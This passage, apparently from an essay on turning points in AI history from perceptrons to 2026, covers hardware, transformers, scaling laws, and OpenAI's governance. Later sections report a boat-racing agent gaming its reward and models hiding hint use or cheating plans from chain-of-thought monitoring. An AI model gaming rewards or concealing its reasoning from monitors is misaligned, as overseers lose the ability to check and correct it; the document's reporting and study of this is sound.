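A single-layer perceptron multiplies A by a weight *a* and B by a weight *b*, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. The top row requires *t* to be at least 0. The two middle rows require *a* and *b* each to be greater than *t*, and since *t* isn't negative, *a* + *b* must also be greater than *t*. But the bottom row requires *a* + *b* to be no greater than *t*, so no choice of weights works.

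A second layer solves the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is 1, another can detect that both are, and a third can output 1 when only the first unit is active. In 1969, though, nobody had a good way to train networks with several layers.

Minsky and Papert also proved more general results, for instance that a perceptron whose parts each see only a few points of an image can't tell whether a shape is all in one piece. *Perceptrons* contained no such proof about multilayer networks, only a judgement that training them was hopeless. *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis*, a set of university course notes, contrasts the theorems with the false conclusions researchers drew. For example, they went from "no known learning algorithm" for multilayer networks to "no learning algorithm exists".

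The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) that this step was social rather than logical. He interviewed many of the people involved and found that most of Rosenblatt's potential allies had left the field before the book came out. Bernard Widrow was applying his learning method to antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute moved to symbolic AI and robotics when its funding for neural networks ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt kept working on a perceptron called Tobermory, which he hoped would see, hear and speak, but he couldn't get the money for a large project. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

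Funding depended on two military agencies. The Office of Naval Research made grants of about $40,000 or $50,000, while the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA had chosen to fund symbolic AI. If it had split its money between that and neural networks, more people would probably have been working on multilayer networks in 1969, and somebody could have answered Minsky and Papert with results. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block pointed out in a 1970 review that they had analysed only the simplest perceptrons, but he could offer little more than promising early work on the others.

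Two former Navy officials doubted that more money would have helped. Marshall Yovits told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time, and Marvin Denicoff said that large sums don't always make the difference. Both men had worked at the agency that declined to pay for the large projects, so they had some stake in this view, but they also knew the work well.

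Minsky and Papert's 1969 book is a weaker candidate for a critical juncture, by Capoccia and Kelemen's measures, than the funding decisions of the early and mid-1960s. The book made an existing outcome somewhat more certain. Its arguments were already well known by then, and Allen Newell, one of the founders of symbolic AI, later judged that symbolic AI had essentially established itself as the main approach by 1965.

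The effect lasted about twenty years. Haigh found that the major AI textbooks of the late 1970s and early 1980s dealt entirely with symbolic methods, and that one of them dismissed neural networks in two sentences. But researchers in Europe and Japan went on studying neural networks, often as models of the brain, and some of them later helped lead the field's revival.

Historians still dispute how much the mathematics mattered. Olazaran starts from the principle that one side's technical superiority results from how a controversy ends, so it can't explain why the controversy ended that way. This principle is hard to accept for a theorem about XOR, which would be true whichever side had won. His evidence supports the narrower claim that people treated an open question as settled much better, but it doesn't show that the neglected approach would soon have worked.

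Later disputes also affected how people told the history of the perceptrons controversy. Olazaran (1996) argued in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that researchers rewrote the official history after neural networks revived. Papert (1988) complained that the standard version gave him a part in a "romantic story" that read like a fairy tale.

### The AI winters

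Researchers call a slump in funding and interest an "AI winter". The conventional account includes two, which the archived Wikipedia article *AI winter* dates to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. It often attributes the first to James Lighthill, an applied mathematician who reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. In the *Lighthill Report* (1972), he described his review as a lay person's view after two months of reading.

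Lighthill divided AI into industrial automation, computer studies of the brain, and an attempt to join the two by building robots. He approved of the first two and thought the third had failed. His report did not attack neural networks. Olazaran notes that it gave neural network research as much attention as symbolic AI, and the cuts that followed fell mainly on robotics.

A different reviewer might have written a kinder report, but the Council had some influence over its content. The historian Jon Agar found in Lighthill's papers that officials had steered the supposedly independent review from the start (*What is science for?*, 2020). Haigh goes further, saying that officials commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) leaves open how much the steering influenced Lighthill, who had believed throughout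 his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Replacing him would have changed less than it seems, because the Council would still have doubted Edinburgh.

The damage in Britain lasted roughly a decade. In 1982 the computer scientist Roger Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities, and the government soon launched a large computing programme, Alvey. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, partly because Michie had taken a less central role. Michie continued to complain that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty.

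Haigh doubts that the Lighthill report caused an international collapse, or that there was one. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, he points out that Congress restricted ARPA to work with direct military relevance in 1973, for reasons related to Vietnam rather than Lighthill. He also found that membership of the main American association for AI researchers nearly tripled during what were supposedly the worst years, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Joining an association takes little commitment, and membership is a poor measure of grants at the few laboratories that had relied on ARPA, but the growth is still good evidence against a general retreat from AI.

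The slump of the late 1980s was much larger. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with human specialists. The best-known example, described in Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' orders into working configurations. XCON began with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Investors rushed in, Japan announced a national project, and the American and British governments responded with their own. Companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold expensive workstations for Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Eve Phillips (1999) studied these two companies, among other firms, in *If It Works, It's Not AI*.

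The boom ended because the systems cost too much to maintain. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its own systems, and few other companies could afford that. The market for Lisp machines had collapsed in 1987, and at the end of that year DARPA (formerly ARPA) dropped its flagship plan for a self-driving military vehicle. Conference attendance peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999.

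The collapse was a tipping point rather than a critical juncture, since no single decision seems to have caused it. In 1984 the AI researcher Drew McDermott described almost exactly what was coming, including the failed vehicle and bankrupt start-ups, as a worst case for the next five years. Different funders might have slowed the decline, but they couldn't have made the rules cheap to maintain.

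It did have some effect on the direction of research. As researchers lost faith in hand-written rules, they gave more attention to probability, robots that learn from their surroundings, and neural networks. Haigh studied AI at Manchester in the early 1990s, and students who started the year after him studied neural networks in an ordinary second-year course.

### Backpropagation before 1986

The missing method for training multilayer networks was backpropagation. It starts with the error in the network's output and calculates how a small change in each weight of the last layer would affect that error. It uses those results to do the same for the layer before, and so on back to the input. Then it moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The method needs units whose output changes smoothly. Rosenblatt's units switched abruptly from 0 to 1, so a small change in a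 weight usually had no effect and didn't show which direction would reduce the error.

Several people independently found versions of backpropagation. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker lists versions from 1963 and 1976. Control engineers used closely related mathematics in the 1950s and 1960s, and one researcher whom Olazaran quotes suspected that nobody had yet found the earliest version.

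Paul Werbos came closest to changing the history of neural networks. As a doctoral student at Harvard in the early 1970s, he proposed training them with backpropagation. His thesis committee found the work too complicated and told him to consult someone reputable, so he went to see Minsky. By Werbos's account, he told Minsky that smooth units would overcome the limits described in *Perceptrons*. Minsky replied that everyone in the field knew neurons were either on or off, and that the idea wasn't promising. Werbos turned to forecasting instead, and published the method in his 1974 thesis.

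The details come from an interview almost twenty years later, but Minsky also remembered the idea. When Olazaran asked him about funding, Minsky mentioned someone who had thought of backpropagation around 1970, though he couldn't recall the name until Olazaran suggested it. The episode fits the minimal-rewrite rule unusually well because Minsky had the proposal and turned it down.

The effect of a kinder answer is less certain, and even Minsky and Papert disagreed about it. Minsky thought that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive, because backpropagation typically needed about 100,000 repetitions. Papert said that the famous demonstrations of the 1980s were so small that anyone could easily have run them in 1970, but he thought it wouldn't have mattered because nobody was paying attention. Both men still had doubts about backpropagation when they said this, so neither had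 much reason to exaggerate a missed opportunity.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation in *Nature*. The mathematics was much the same as in earlier versions, but this time researchers took it up. By then, Olazaran argues, an organised group was promoting neural networks, symbolic AI was struggling with some problems in perception, and parallel computers had become a serious subject. In 1985 Hinton and two colleagues had published another way to train multilayer networks, the Boltzmann machine. If Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had all worked on something else, interest in neural networks would probably still have revived within a few years.

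The revival had limits. In *Why did it take so long for deep networks to be invented?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explains that researchers saw no benefit from using more than one to three hidden layers, the layers between input and output. The signal that guides learning faded as it passed back through the network. If each layer passes on a quarter of the signal, about a millionth is left after ten layers. So even if everyone had believed Werbos, he would have had more problems to solve.

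### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues that research ideas often win because they suit the computers and software of their time rather than because they are better than the alternatives. She calls this the "hardware lottery". Sutton's argument about the falling cost of computing treats computation as one quantity, but on Hooker's account it also matters which calculations have become cheap.

Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers. The ordinary processors (CPUs) of the 1980s and 1990s could run almost any program, but they executed instructions more or less one at a time and fetched data from memory through a narrow channel. Networks with many layers needed more computation than these CPUs could handle. Neural networks were also cumbersome to write in Lisp and Prolog, the usual AI languages until the mid-1990s, because these languages were made for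 logical expressions.

Some engineers built different machines, such as the Connection Machine of 1985. It had a highly parallel design, but Hooker counts it among several machines that favoured logic programming and suited neural networks poorly. Its maker went bankrupt after losing its DARPA funding. Other engineers designed chips specifically for neural networks, including an analogue one in 1991, but each new version needed custom silicon and there was no mass market to pay for it. Ordinary processors were also improving so quickly that a specialised machine could be out of date soon after it went on sale.

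The mass market came from video games. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do many simple calculations at once because a screen has many points to draw, and the same ability suits neural networks. Researchers began training networks on them in about 2004. Hooker notes that a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network to recognise cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

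Nobody designed graphics chips to revive neural networks, so the match between the two was lucky. The chips themselves seem to have depended less on luck, because millions of people wanted better-looking games and some company would almost certainly have sold them parallel processors. A more plausible branch point is Nvidia's 2006 release of CUDA, software that let programmers use its GPUs for work other than graphics. Many people were sceptical of it at the time. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* says that the 2012 breakthrough would have been impossible without CUDA. But some of the networks on Hooker's list ran on GPUs before CUDA existed, so without it the breakthrough might only have been delayed.

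Hooker concedes that there is little evidence about how an idea would have fared on other hardware. Her best comparison is capsule networks, a newer design for computer vision. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and other AI chips, so researchers have found them hard to explore. This shows that hardware can hold an idea back, but not that the idea is good. *Beyond Moore's Law* makes the related point that the hardware lottery also speeds up ideas that suit the available hardware, as it did for deep learning once GPUs were available.

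*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence hardware, creating demand for it by writing programs before it is widely available. Bell Labs tried something like this with neural network chips for reading handwritten digits. But a new generation of chips typically takes two to three years and costs $30–80 million to develop, which few academic groups could have paid. Before 2012, they mostly had to use the hardware that gamers and offices were buying.

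### AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a neural network called AlexNet in the annual ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had put together. Competing programs learned from about 1.2 million of them, then made five guesses, from 1,000 categories, at what each new photograph showed. AlexNet failed on 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which wasn't a neural network. Within a few years most computer vision researchers had switched to AlexNet's approach.

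AlexNet looks much less sudden when compared with the networks that came before it. Hooker cites work on GPUs from 2004, 2005 and 2006, and deeper networks that Dan Cireșan and his colleagues trained on them in 2010 and 2011. Cireșan's group had already won a contest in recognising traffic signs. By 2012 the training photographs were public, GPUs were on sale, and at least one other team knew how to train large networks on them. If Krizhevsky had chosen another project, someone else would probably have had a similar success within two or three years.

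Understanding AI puts more weight on individuals. It credits the boom to Hinton, who had promoted neural networks for decades, to Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, and to Li, who all persisted despite widespread criticism. Of their three contributions, Li's ImageNet dataset may have been the hardest to replace quickly. Several groups could train a neural network, and GPUs had other uses. But large networks show their advantage only with a lot of data, and a dataset of that size took years to assemble. The decision to build ImageNet might therefore be more of a branch point than the competition that made it famous.

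### Whether deep learning could have come earlier

By 1989, computers could train a useful multilayer network if the problem was small enough. That year, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained one on 7,291 images of handwritten digits. Training took three days on a workstation, and a recent laptop can repeat it in about 90 seconds. By 1996, NCR was building the laboratory's digit recognition into machines that read cheques.

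AlexNet needed much more computing. Training took between five and six days on two gaming GPUs that together cost roughly $1,000. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same training on $1,000 of hardware would have taken about six months in 2002 and about fifteen years in 1992. Hardware that could finish in the same time as the GPUs would have cost about $32,000 in 2002 and $1 million in 1992. These figures are rough, since GPUs improved faster than ordinary processors for this kind of work. A well-funded laboratory could probably have afforded one such run in 2002, but perhaps only a government programme or a large company could have done so in 1992.

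But nobody in 1992 or 2002 knew which network to train, and finding out would take many failed attempts. In the early 1990s, according to a post on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, testing one change to LeCun's network on 60,000 examples could take three weeks. At that rate, a researcher with one machine could test about 17 changes a year. To save time, people compared designs on small samples and assumed, often wrongly, that the best one would also be best on large samples. Cheap computing therefore mattered at least as much for discovering the method as for using it.

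The 1970s were even less promising. A commenter on *The perceptron controversy*, a LessWrong post, argues that early computers were affordable because they reused one small piece of silicon, while a parallel network would have needed far more silicon, which was then the expensive part. Papert may well be right that someone could have run the small 1986 demonstrations in 1970, but they would not have led to larger systems.

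A lack of data would also have held people back. ImageNet's photographs came from the web, which barely existed in 1992. By 2002 the web had plenty of pictures, but labelling a million of them would have been slow without the online marketplaces for small tasks that Li's team later used. The post *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* identifies no single thing that could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years, only steady support for the organisations that improve shared software and hardware.

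It therefore seems easy to imagine the breakthrough coming a few years earlier or later. If ImageNet had started sooner, or if more people had followed up the GPU experiments of 2004, it might have come in 2008 or 2009. A breakthrough ten years earlier would have required several changes at once, which goes against the minimal-rewrite rule, and one twenty years earlier would have required a different computer industry. More support for neural networks in the 1970s and 1980s could still have changed how the field developed. Researchers might have solved the training problems while computers were slow and then improved their results steadily as computing prices fell, without a sudden breakthrough in 2012.

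AI research would probably have moved away from hand-written rules that treated knowledge as certain even without Rosenblatt, Werbos or Krizhevsky. Researchers who disagreed about neural networks were making that move, and many of them were turning to learning from data. From the 1970s, a group at IBM trained speech recognition systems on large amounts of text, without neural networks or much knowledge of grammar. Its best source was 100 million words of legal documents that the company had transcribed for its defence in antitrust cases. By about 1992, statistical methods like these had displaced hand-written rules in most research on language. Judea Pearl separately rebuilt much of AI's reasoning on probability in the 1980s.

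The dominance of neural networks looks more contingent. People could trace an answer from Pearl's systems through a chain of meaningful relationships that human experts had defined, whereas the weights in a neural network don't correspond to any identifiable piece of knowledge. If the cheapest mass-market chips had happened to suit Pearl's kind of calculation, AI might have developed into something easier to inspect. This is the most interesting alternative path in the period, but the evidence for it is thin, because nobody has shown that such systems could have matched AlexNet at classifying photographs on any hardware.

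## Branch points in AI since 2012

By the middle of the 2010s, most AI researchers agreed on neural networks but not on what the networks should learn from. Over the next decade they settled mainly on text, and a few companies came to control the most capable systems. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) traces today's leading AI products back through what each depended on to find the decisive choices. It concludes that some of the most consequential turns were management decisions about openness, ownership and deployment rather than technical breakthroughs. Working backwards from the winners tends to make earlier steps look necessary, and Fletcher and Khan mark many of their links as hypotheses. Their conclusion is still plausible, because several people often discover the same technical idea, while only OpenAI's board could dismiss the company's head.

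### Games or language

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. It relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Many researchers saw games as the training ground for general intelligence, and in 2019 OpenAI's agents beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2. OpenAI had also been training language models, starting with the first GPT in 2018, which learned by predicting the next word in several thousand books. GPT-3, in 2020, was about 1,500 times as large and could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples. Language models then became the main approach to building general intelligence.

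There were strong reasons to move from games to language models. Games provide automatic scores and unlimited practice, which most useful work does not. Text was easy to obtain and already contained much of what people know. Somebody would probably have scaled up language models eventually, but it was less certain that they would come before capable agents. As Fletcher and Khan describe, Google ran two research organisations in parallel until April 2023: Google Brain, which favoured scaling, and DeepMind, which had a reinforcement learning programme. If OpenAI had spent its 2019 budget on richer game worlds, capable agents might have come first and learned language later.

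That order would have mattered for alignment. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and outscored human players. Nobody could explain the mistake to the agent because it couldn't process language. A language model is trained on many descriptions of what people want, can follow instructions, and can reason in words that people can check. Its training data also includes text about deception and about how people test AI systems, which makes Yudkowsky's worry about systems that recognise tests more pressing.

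Researchers disagree about how much of this advantage will last. Since 2024, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning on language models, so the two routes have partly merged. A model first trained on human text may still be easier to direct than one trained from the start to maximize a score, but heavy training on rewards could gradually remove that difference.

### The transformer

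*Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by eight Google researchers, introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions. In "Maria thanked the nurse because she had stayed late", the token "she" might take 70% of its mixture from "nurse", 20% from "Maria" and 10% from the rest.

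The usual alternative at the time was the LSTM, or long short-term memory network, which keeps a running summary of fixed size as it reads. An LSTM has to finish one token before starting the next, which leaves much of a GPU idle, whereas a transformer can process a whole training text at once. In Hooker's terms, the transformer won the hardware lottery. Its drawback is that doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons.

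Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the gain came from. They took a small modern transformer, reversed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so the measured gain over an LSTM was only 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate effects.

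Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extended these trends to the computation typical of notable models in 2023 and included the other improvements, which gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Because separate gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the total. Together, the switch and a 2022 correction to how developers divided computation between model size and data account for 88%.

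If that is right, one invention mattered far more than the steady stream of smaller ones. But the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, or adjustable weights, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. A small error in the LSTM trend would greatly change the extrapolated gap. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers well, but very little time learning to train large LSTMs. The total is still a factor of 6.5 below 22,000. The team thinks the difference could reflect better data, errors in the trend or many small innovations it did not test.

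The study also compares the transformer only with the design it replaced. Judging whether history depended on the transformer requires estimating what researchers would have used instead, and newer designs give some idea. State-space models and modern recurrent networks keep a fixed-size summary of earlier text, as an LSTM does, but GPUs can train them in parallel. *Priming* (2026) treats the way a model stores earlier text as the fundamental difference between these designs and attention. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) describes Mamba, a state-space model that appeared in late 2023, as competitive with transformers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that an updated LSTM reached a lower error than a transformer with the same training computation.

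A fixed-size summary loses details, so many developers combine the two designs. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) made one of the closest comparisons, replacing three-quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model with recurrent ones and keeping nearly everything else the same. The hybrid matched the original's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, after training on 49% fewer tokens. In smaller experiments, transformers could find an item in a long list but lost track of a value that changed many times. Recurrent networks had the opposite problem, and the hybrids could do both.

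Hybrids have also reached very large sizes. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that 69 of the model's 93 layers use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary, and that a successor released in November kept all 69. Kimi (2026) reports that in its own tests K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models.

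Another Chinese company, MiniMax, had gone the other way in 2025, choosing full attention for its M2 model. As Sun explains in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, MiniMax had built a hybrid that looked as good as full attention on the tests of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The software for alternatives was also less mature. This is the feedback that Arthur described, in which engineers improve the tools for the design that everyone uses, giving the next developer a reason to choose it. The lock-in is only partial, though. VentureBeat reports that MiniMax planned to use sparse attention, which makes fewer comparisons, in its next model, M3.

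The newer designs show that a strong language model doesn't need full attention in every layer. They are weaker evidence that AI would have reached the same point without the transformer, because their inventors learned from it. For example, the recurrent layers Merrill and colleagues used take the same queries, keys and values as attention. Work published before the transformer is better evidence. Researchers had added attention to recurrent translation networks in 2014, and a team at Facebook published a translation system without recurrence a month before the transformer paper. Something similar to the transformer would probably have appeared within a few years.

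Google's decision to publish the transformer may have mattered more than the invention itself, since it gave every rival the design. Fletcher and Khan suggest that Google could have used the paper to bring others together around open standards and rules for responsible deployment. This counterfactual fails the minimal-rewrite rule unless somebody at Google considered the idea, and hardly anyone had reason to in 2017 because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, an innovation whose advantage grows with scale can look modest in small experiments.

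### Scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's error falls in a predictable way as the model, its training data and its training compute grow. Researchers now usually write the relationship as:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited resources, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If α is 0.25, making the model 16 times as large halves the part of the error due to its size.

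A company could now estimate what a large training run would achieve before paying for it, and GPT-3 followed within months. But Kaplan's team had recommended using most extra computation for larger models and too little for more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Gundlach and colleagues summarise later explanations of the error: the 2020 experiments used small models, didn't count some of the parameters, and kept the training warm-up the same length for every model.

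GPT-3 had fewer than 2 training tokens per parameter. With the same computation, OpenAI could have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and expected a better result. The mistake lasted roughly two years. Any large laboratory could test the correction and save money by adopting it, so it was the kind of error Liebowitz and Margolis expect markets to fix.

The scaling laws probably did not depend on OpenAI either. In 2017, a Baidu team led by Joel Hestness reported that deep learning improves predictably with scale. But OpenAI, not Baidu, built GPT-3. OpenAI's willingness to bet on the trend was rarer than knowledge of it, which fits Merton's condition that enough people must be paying attention to a discovery.

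### Human feedback and ChatGPT

GPT-3 continued text rather than answering people, so it might reply to a question with more questions. Developers changed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that the method could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. In early 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the full GPT-3.

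A method devised by alignment researchers had therefore made language models much easier to sell. The method didn't depend on one company, because DeepMind had collaborated on the 2017 work and Anthropic used similar methods. Releasing a chatbot to the public was a more contingent step. Google had a working conversational system, LaMDA, in 2021 but held it back over concerns about safety and its reputation. Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022 and didn't release it either. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Fletcher and Khan note that it reached 100 million users in two months.

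OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, but its release persuaded other companies that waiting was dangerous. Within weeks, Google's leaders declared a "code red". They hurried out a rival, Bard, in February 2023, and the company's market value fell by $100 billion in a day after an error in Bard's promotional material.

Fletcher and Khan think that if Google had released LaMDA in mid-2021, the current landscape would be unrecognisable and Anthropic would probably not exist. The second claim contradicts their own chronology, in which Anthropic was founded by February 2021. The first is hard to assess. There was already visible demand for AI assistants. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, came out in June 2021 and had more than a million users by the time ChatGPT appeared. Some company would probably have had a popular chatbot by 2024. But a delay of a year or more could have given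 another company the lead and governments more time to prepare.

### Reasoning models

From 2020 to 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train such models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and reward the attempts that succeed. The model learns to try several approaches, check its work and go back when it is stuck. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models brought as much improvement as a tenfold increase in ordinary training computation, though they cost much more to run.

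This changed what developers spend money on, but it probably didn't depend on a small cause. Researchers had known since 2022 that language models do better at arithmetic when they write down intermediate steps. Google and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba all previewed reasoning models within about three months of o1. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model showed that a fairly simple form of reinforcement learning could work well on a strong language model. If OpenAI had never tried this approach, another company very likely would have within a year.

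Researchers still dispute how far the method extends beyond problems whose answers a computer can check. The 2024 shift will have brought far more capable agents closer if reasoning learned from mathematics carries over to politics, management and original research; otherwise, it will have sped up developers' progress mainly on problems with easily checked answers.

### Readable or hidden reasoning

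A reasoning model usually has to write its intermediate steps as tokens, which people can read. Developers could instead let it feed its internal numbers straight back into itself, as researchers at Meta and their collaborators did with Coconut, a small system they described in December 2024. This hidden reasoning could be more efficient because one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while an internal state may contain thousands of numbers.

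Whether to keep models' reasoning readable is the clearest case among the technical candidates of a choice that people can still make. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations jointly urged developers to consider how their decisions affect whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. A few companies could agree to keep it readable. Agreeing would be easy while hidden reasoning has no great advantage, and much harder once a rival has profited from it.

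Readable reasoning is already an imperfect safeguard. Anthropic's researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for writing down plans to cheat could teach it to cheat without writing them down. Critics can therefore argue that people would lose less than they imagine without readable reasoning. But long calculations are harder to hide than the use of a hint, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers and needs to write down intermediate results.

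Hybrid designs may weaken that constraint a little. In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, recurrent layers could follow a long series of changes that a transformer could not. Kimi K3 consists mostly of such layers and still writes out its reasoning, so a hybrid design does not necessarily lead to hidden reasoning. Developers could return to models with readable reasoning after a period of hidden reasoning, but they would have to accept any loss of performance.

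### The founding and restructuring of OpenAI

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, with pledges of $1 billion, partly because they worried that Google would dominate advanced AI. Only a few people made this decision, and some of them could easily have put their money elsewhere. Without OpenAI, Google would probably still have built large language models, but the public would probably have seen them later, because Google tended to publish research and hold back products.

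OpenAI had fewer alternatives in the restructuring that followed. In 2019 it created a company that could pay investors a limited profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Fletcher and Khan call this a logical evolution because donations could not pay for research on that scale. They give more weight to OpenAI's decision in 2020 to keep GPT-3 on its own computers and sell access through a programming interface, or API. OpenAI explained that it could respond to misuse of an API but could not take back a model it had given away. The arrangement also let it charge customers and protect the model as an asset. Fletcher and Khan consider continuing open research at this point the most consequential path not taken. They expect that sharing GPT-3 would have led to more varied experiments, though they have no comparable case to test this.

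In late 2020 and early 2021, a group of senior researchers left OpenAI over its approach to safety and founded Anthropic. The split created a company with a serious safety programme, but it also added a strong competitor to the race that the founders had partly hoped to moderate.

Fletcher and Khan also list Superalignment as a dead end. OpenAI formed this team in 2023 for a four-year programme on controlling highly capable AI, then dissolved it within a year. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, said publicly that safety had lost out to products, then moved to Anthropic. Some of the work could continue there, so the lasting loss was mainly to OpenAI.

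Small causes had more influence on OpenAI's later restructuring. The company planned to end its non-profit's control of the business but dropped the idea in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. When it reorganised that October, the non-profit kept the power to appoint the board and held about a quarter of the shares. The two officials had helped preserve the non-profit's control, but nobody yet knows whether it will ever use that control against the company's commercial interests.

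### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive. They included Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a member of the AlexNet team. The board said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

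A single vote could have prevented the dismissal, so the crisis easily meets the requirement that a branch point have a modest cause. Its outcome was less sensitive to small changes, because employees expected to sell shares at a high price and Microsoft needed the technology, which gave both strong reasons to resist the board. If the directors had held out, much of the staff might have continued the same research at Microsoft, which would have changed who controlled the research more than its content.

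Fletcher and Khan see effects in the departures that followed. Sutskever, Leike, the technology chief Mira Murati and others left in 2024, and the people who favoured more caution ended up at Anthropic or at new companies. Some might have left anyway, since the disagreement over commercial pace was much older than the crisis. Capoccia and Kelemen's temporal leverage is little help here, because people dispute whether the effects are real. If the effects have lasted for nearly three years, the ratio is about 210 to 1, higher than for Germany in January 1933, but mostly because the crisis was so short.

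### Open release of model weights

Anyone with a model's weights can run it, modify it and remove its safeguards. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, began trying to reproduce GPT-3 soon after OpenAI chose not to release its weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. That July Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and allowed most commercial uses. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025, and those of Kimi K3 followed in 2026.

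Each release was a free choice, and a company can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The leak also shows that one person can make this choice for a company. But many companies now release open models, including French and Chinese companies with their own commercial reasons. If Meta had withheld its models, as Google withheld LaMDA, open models would probably have been weaker for a year or two.

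The dispute is about how much difference openness makes at the frontier. K3's developer says it still trails the best closed models, so those who want to restrict dangerous capabilities might gain some months by persuading the leading companies to keep their weights private. Narayanan and Kapoor think such delays are too short to be worth much. Fletcher and Khan value openness because it lets more people experiment, but they acknowledge that it moves risk outside stable institutions. Once a model's weights are released, though, no one can regain control over who uses it.

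### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The government could have chosen narrower rules or none, and a fairly small number of officials designed the policy. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, a chip just within the limits. The government tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia then sold China a weaker chip, the H20.

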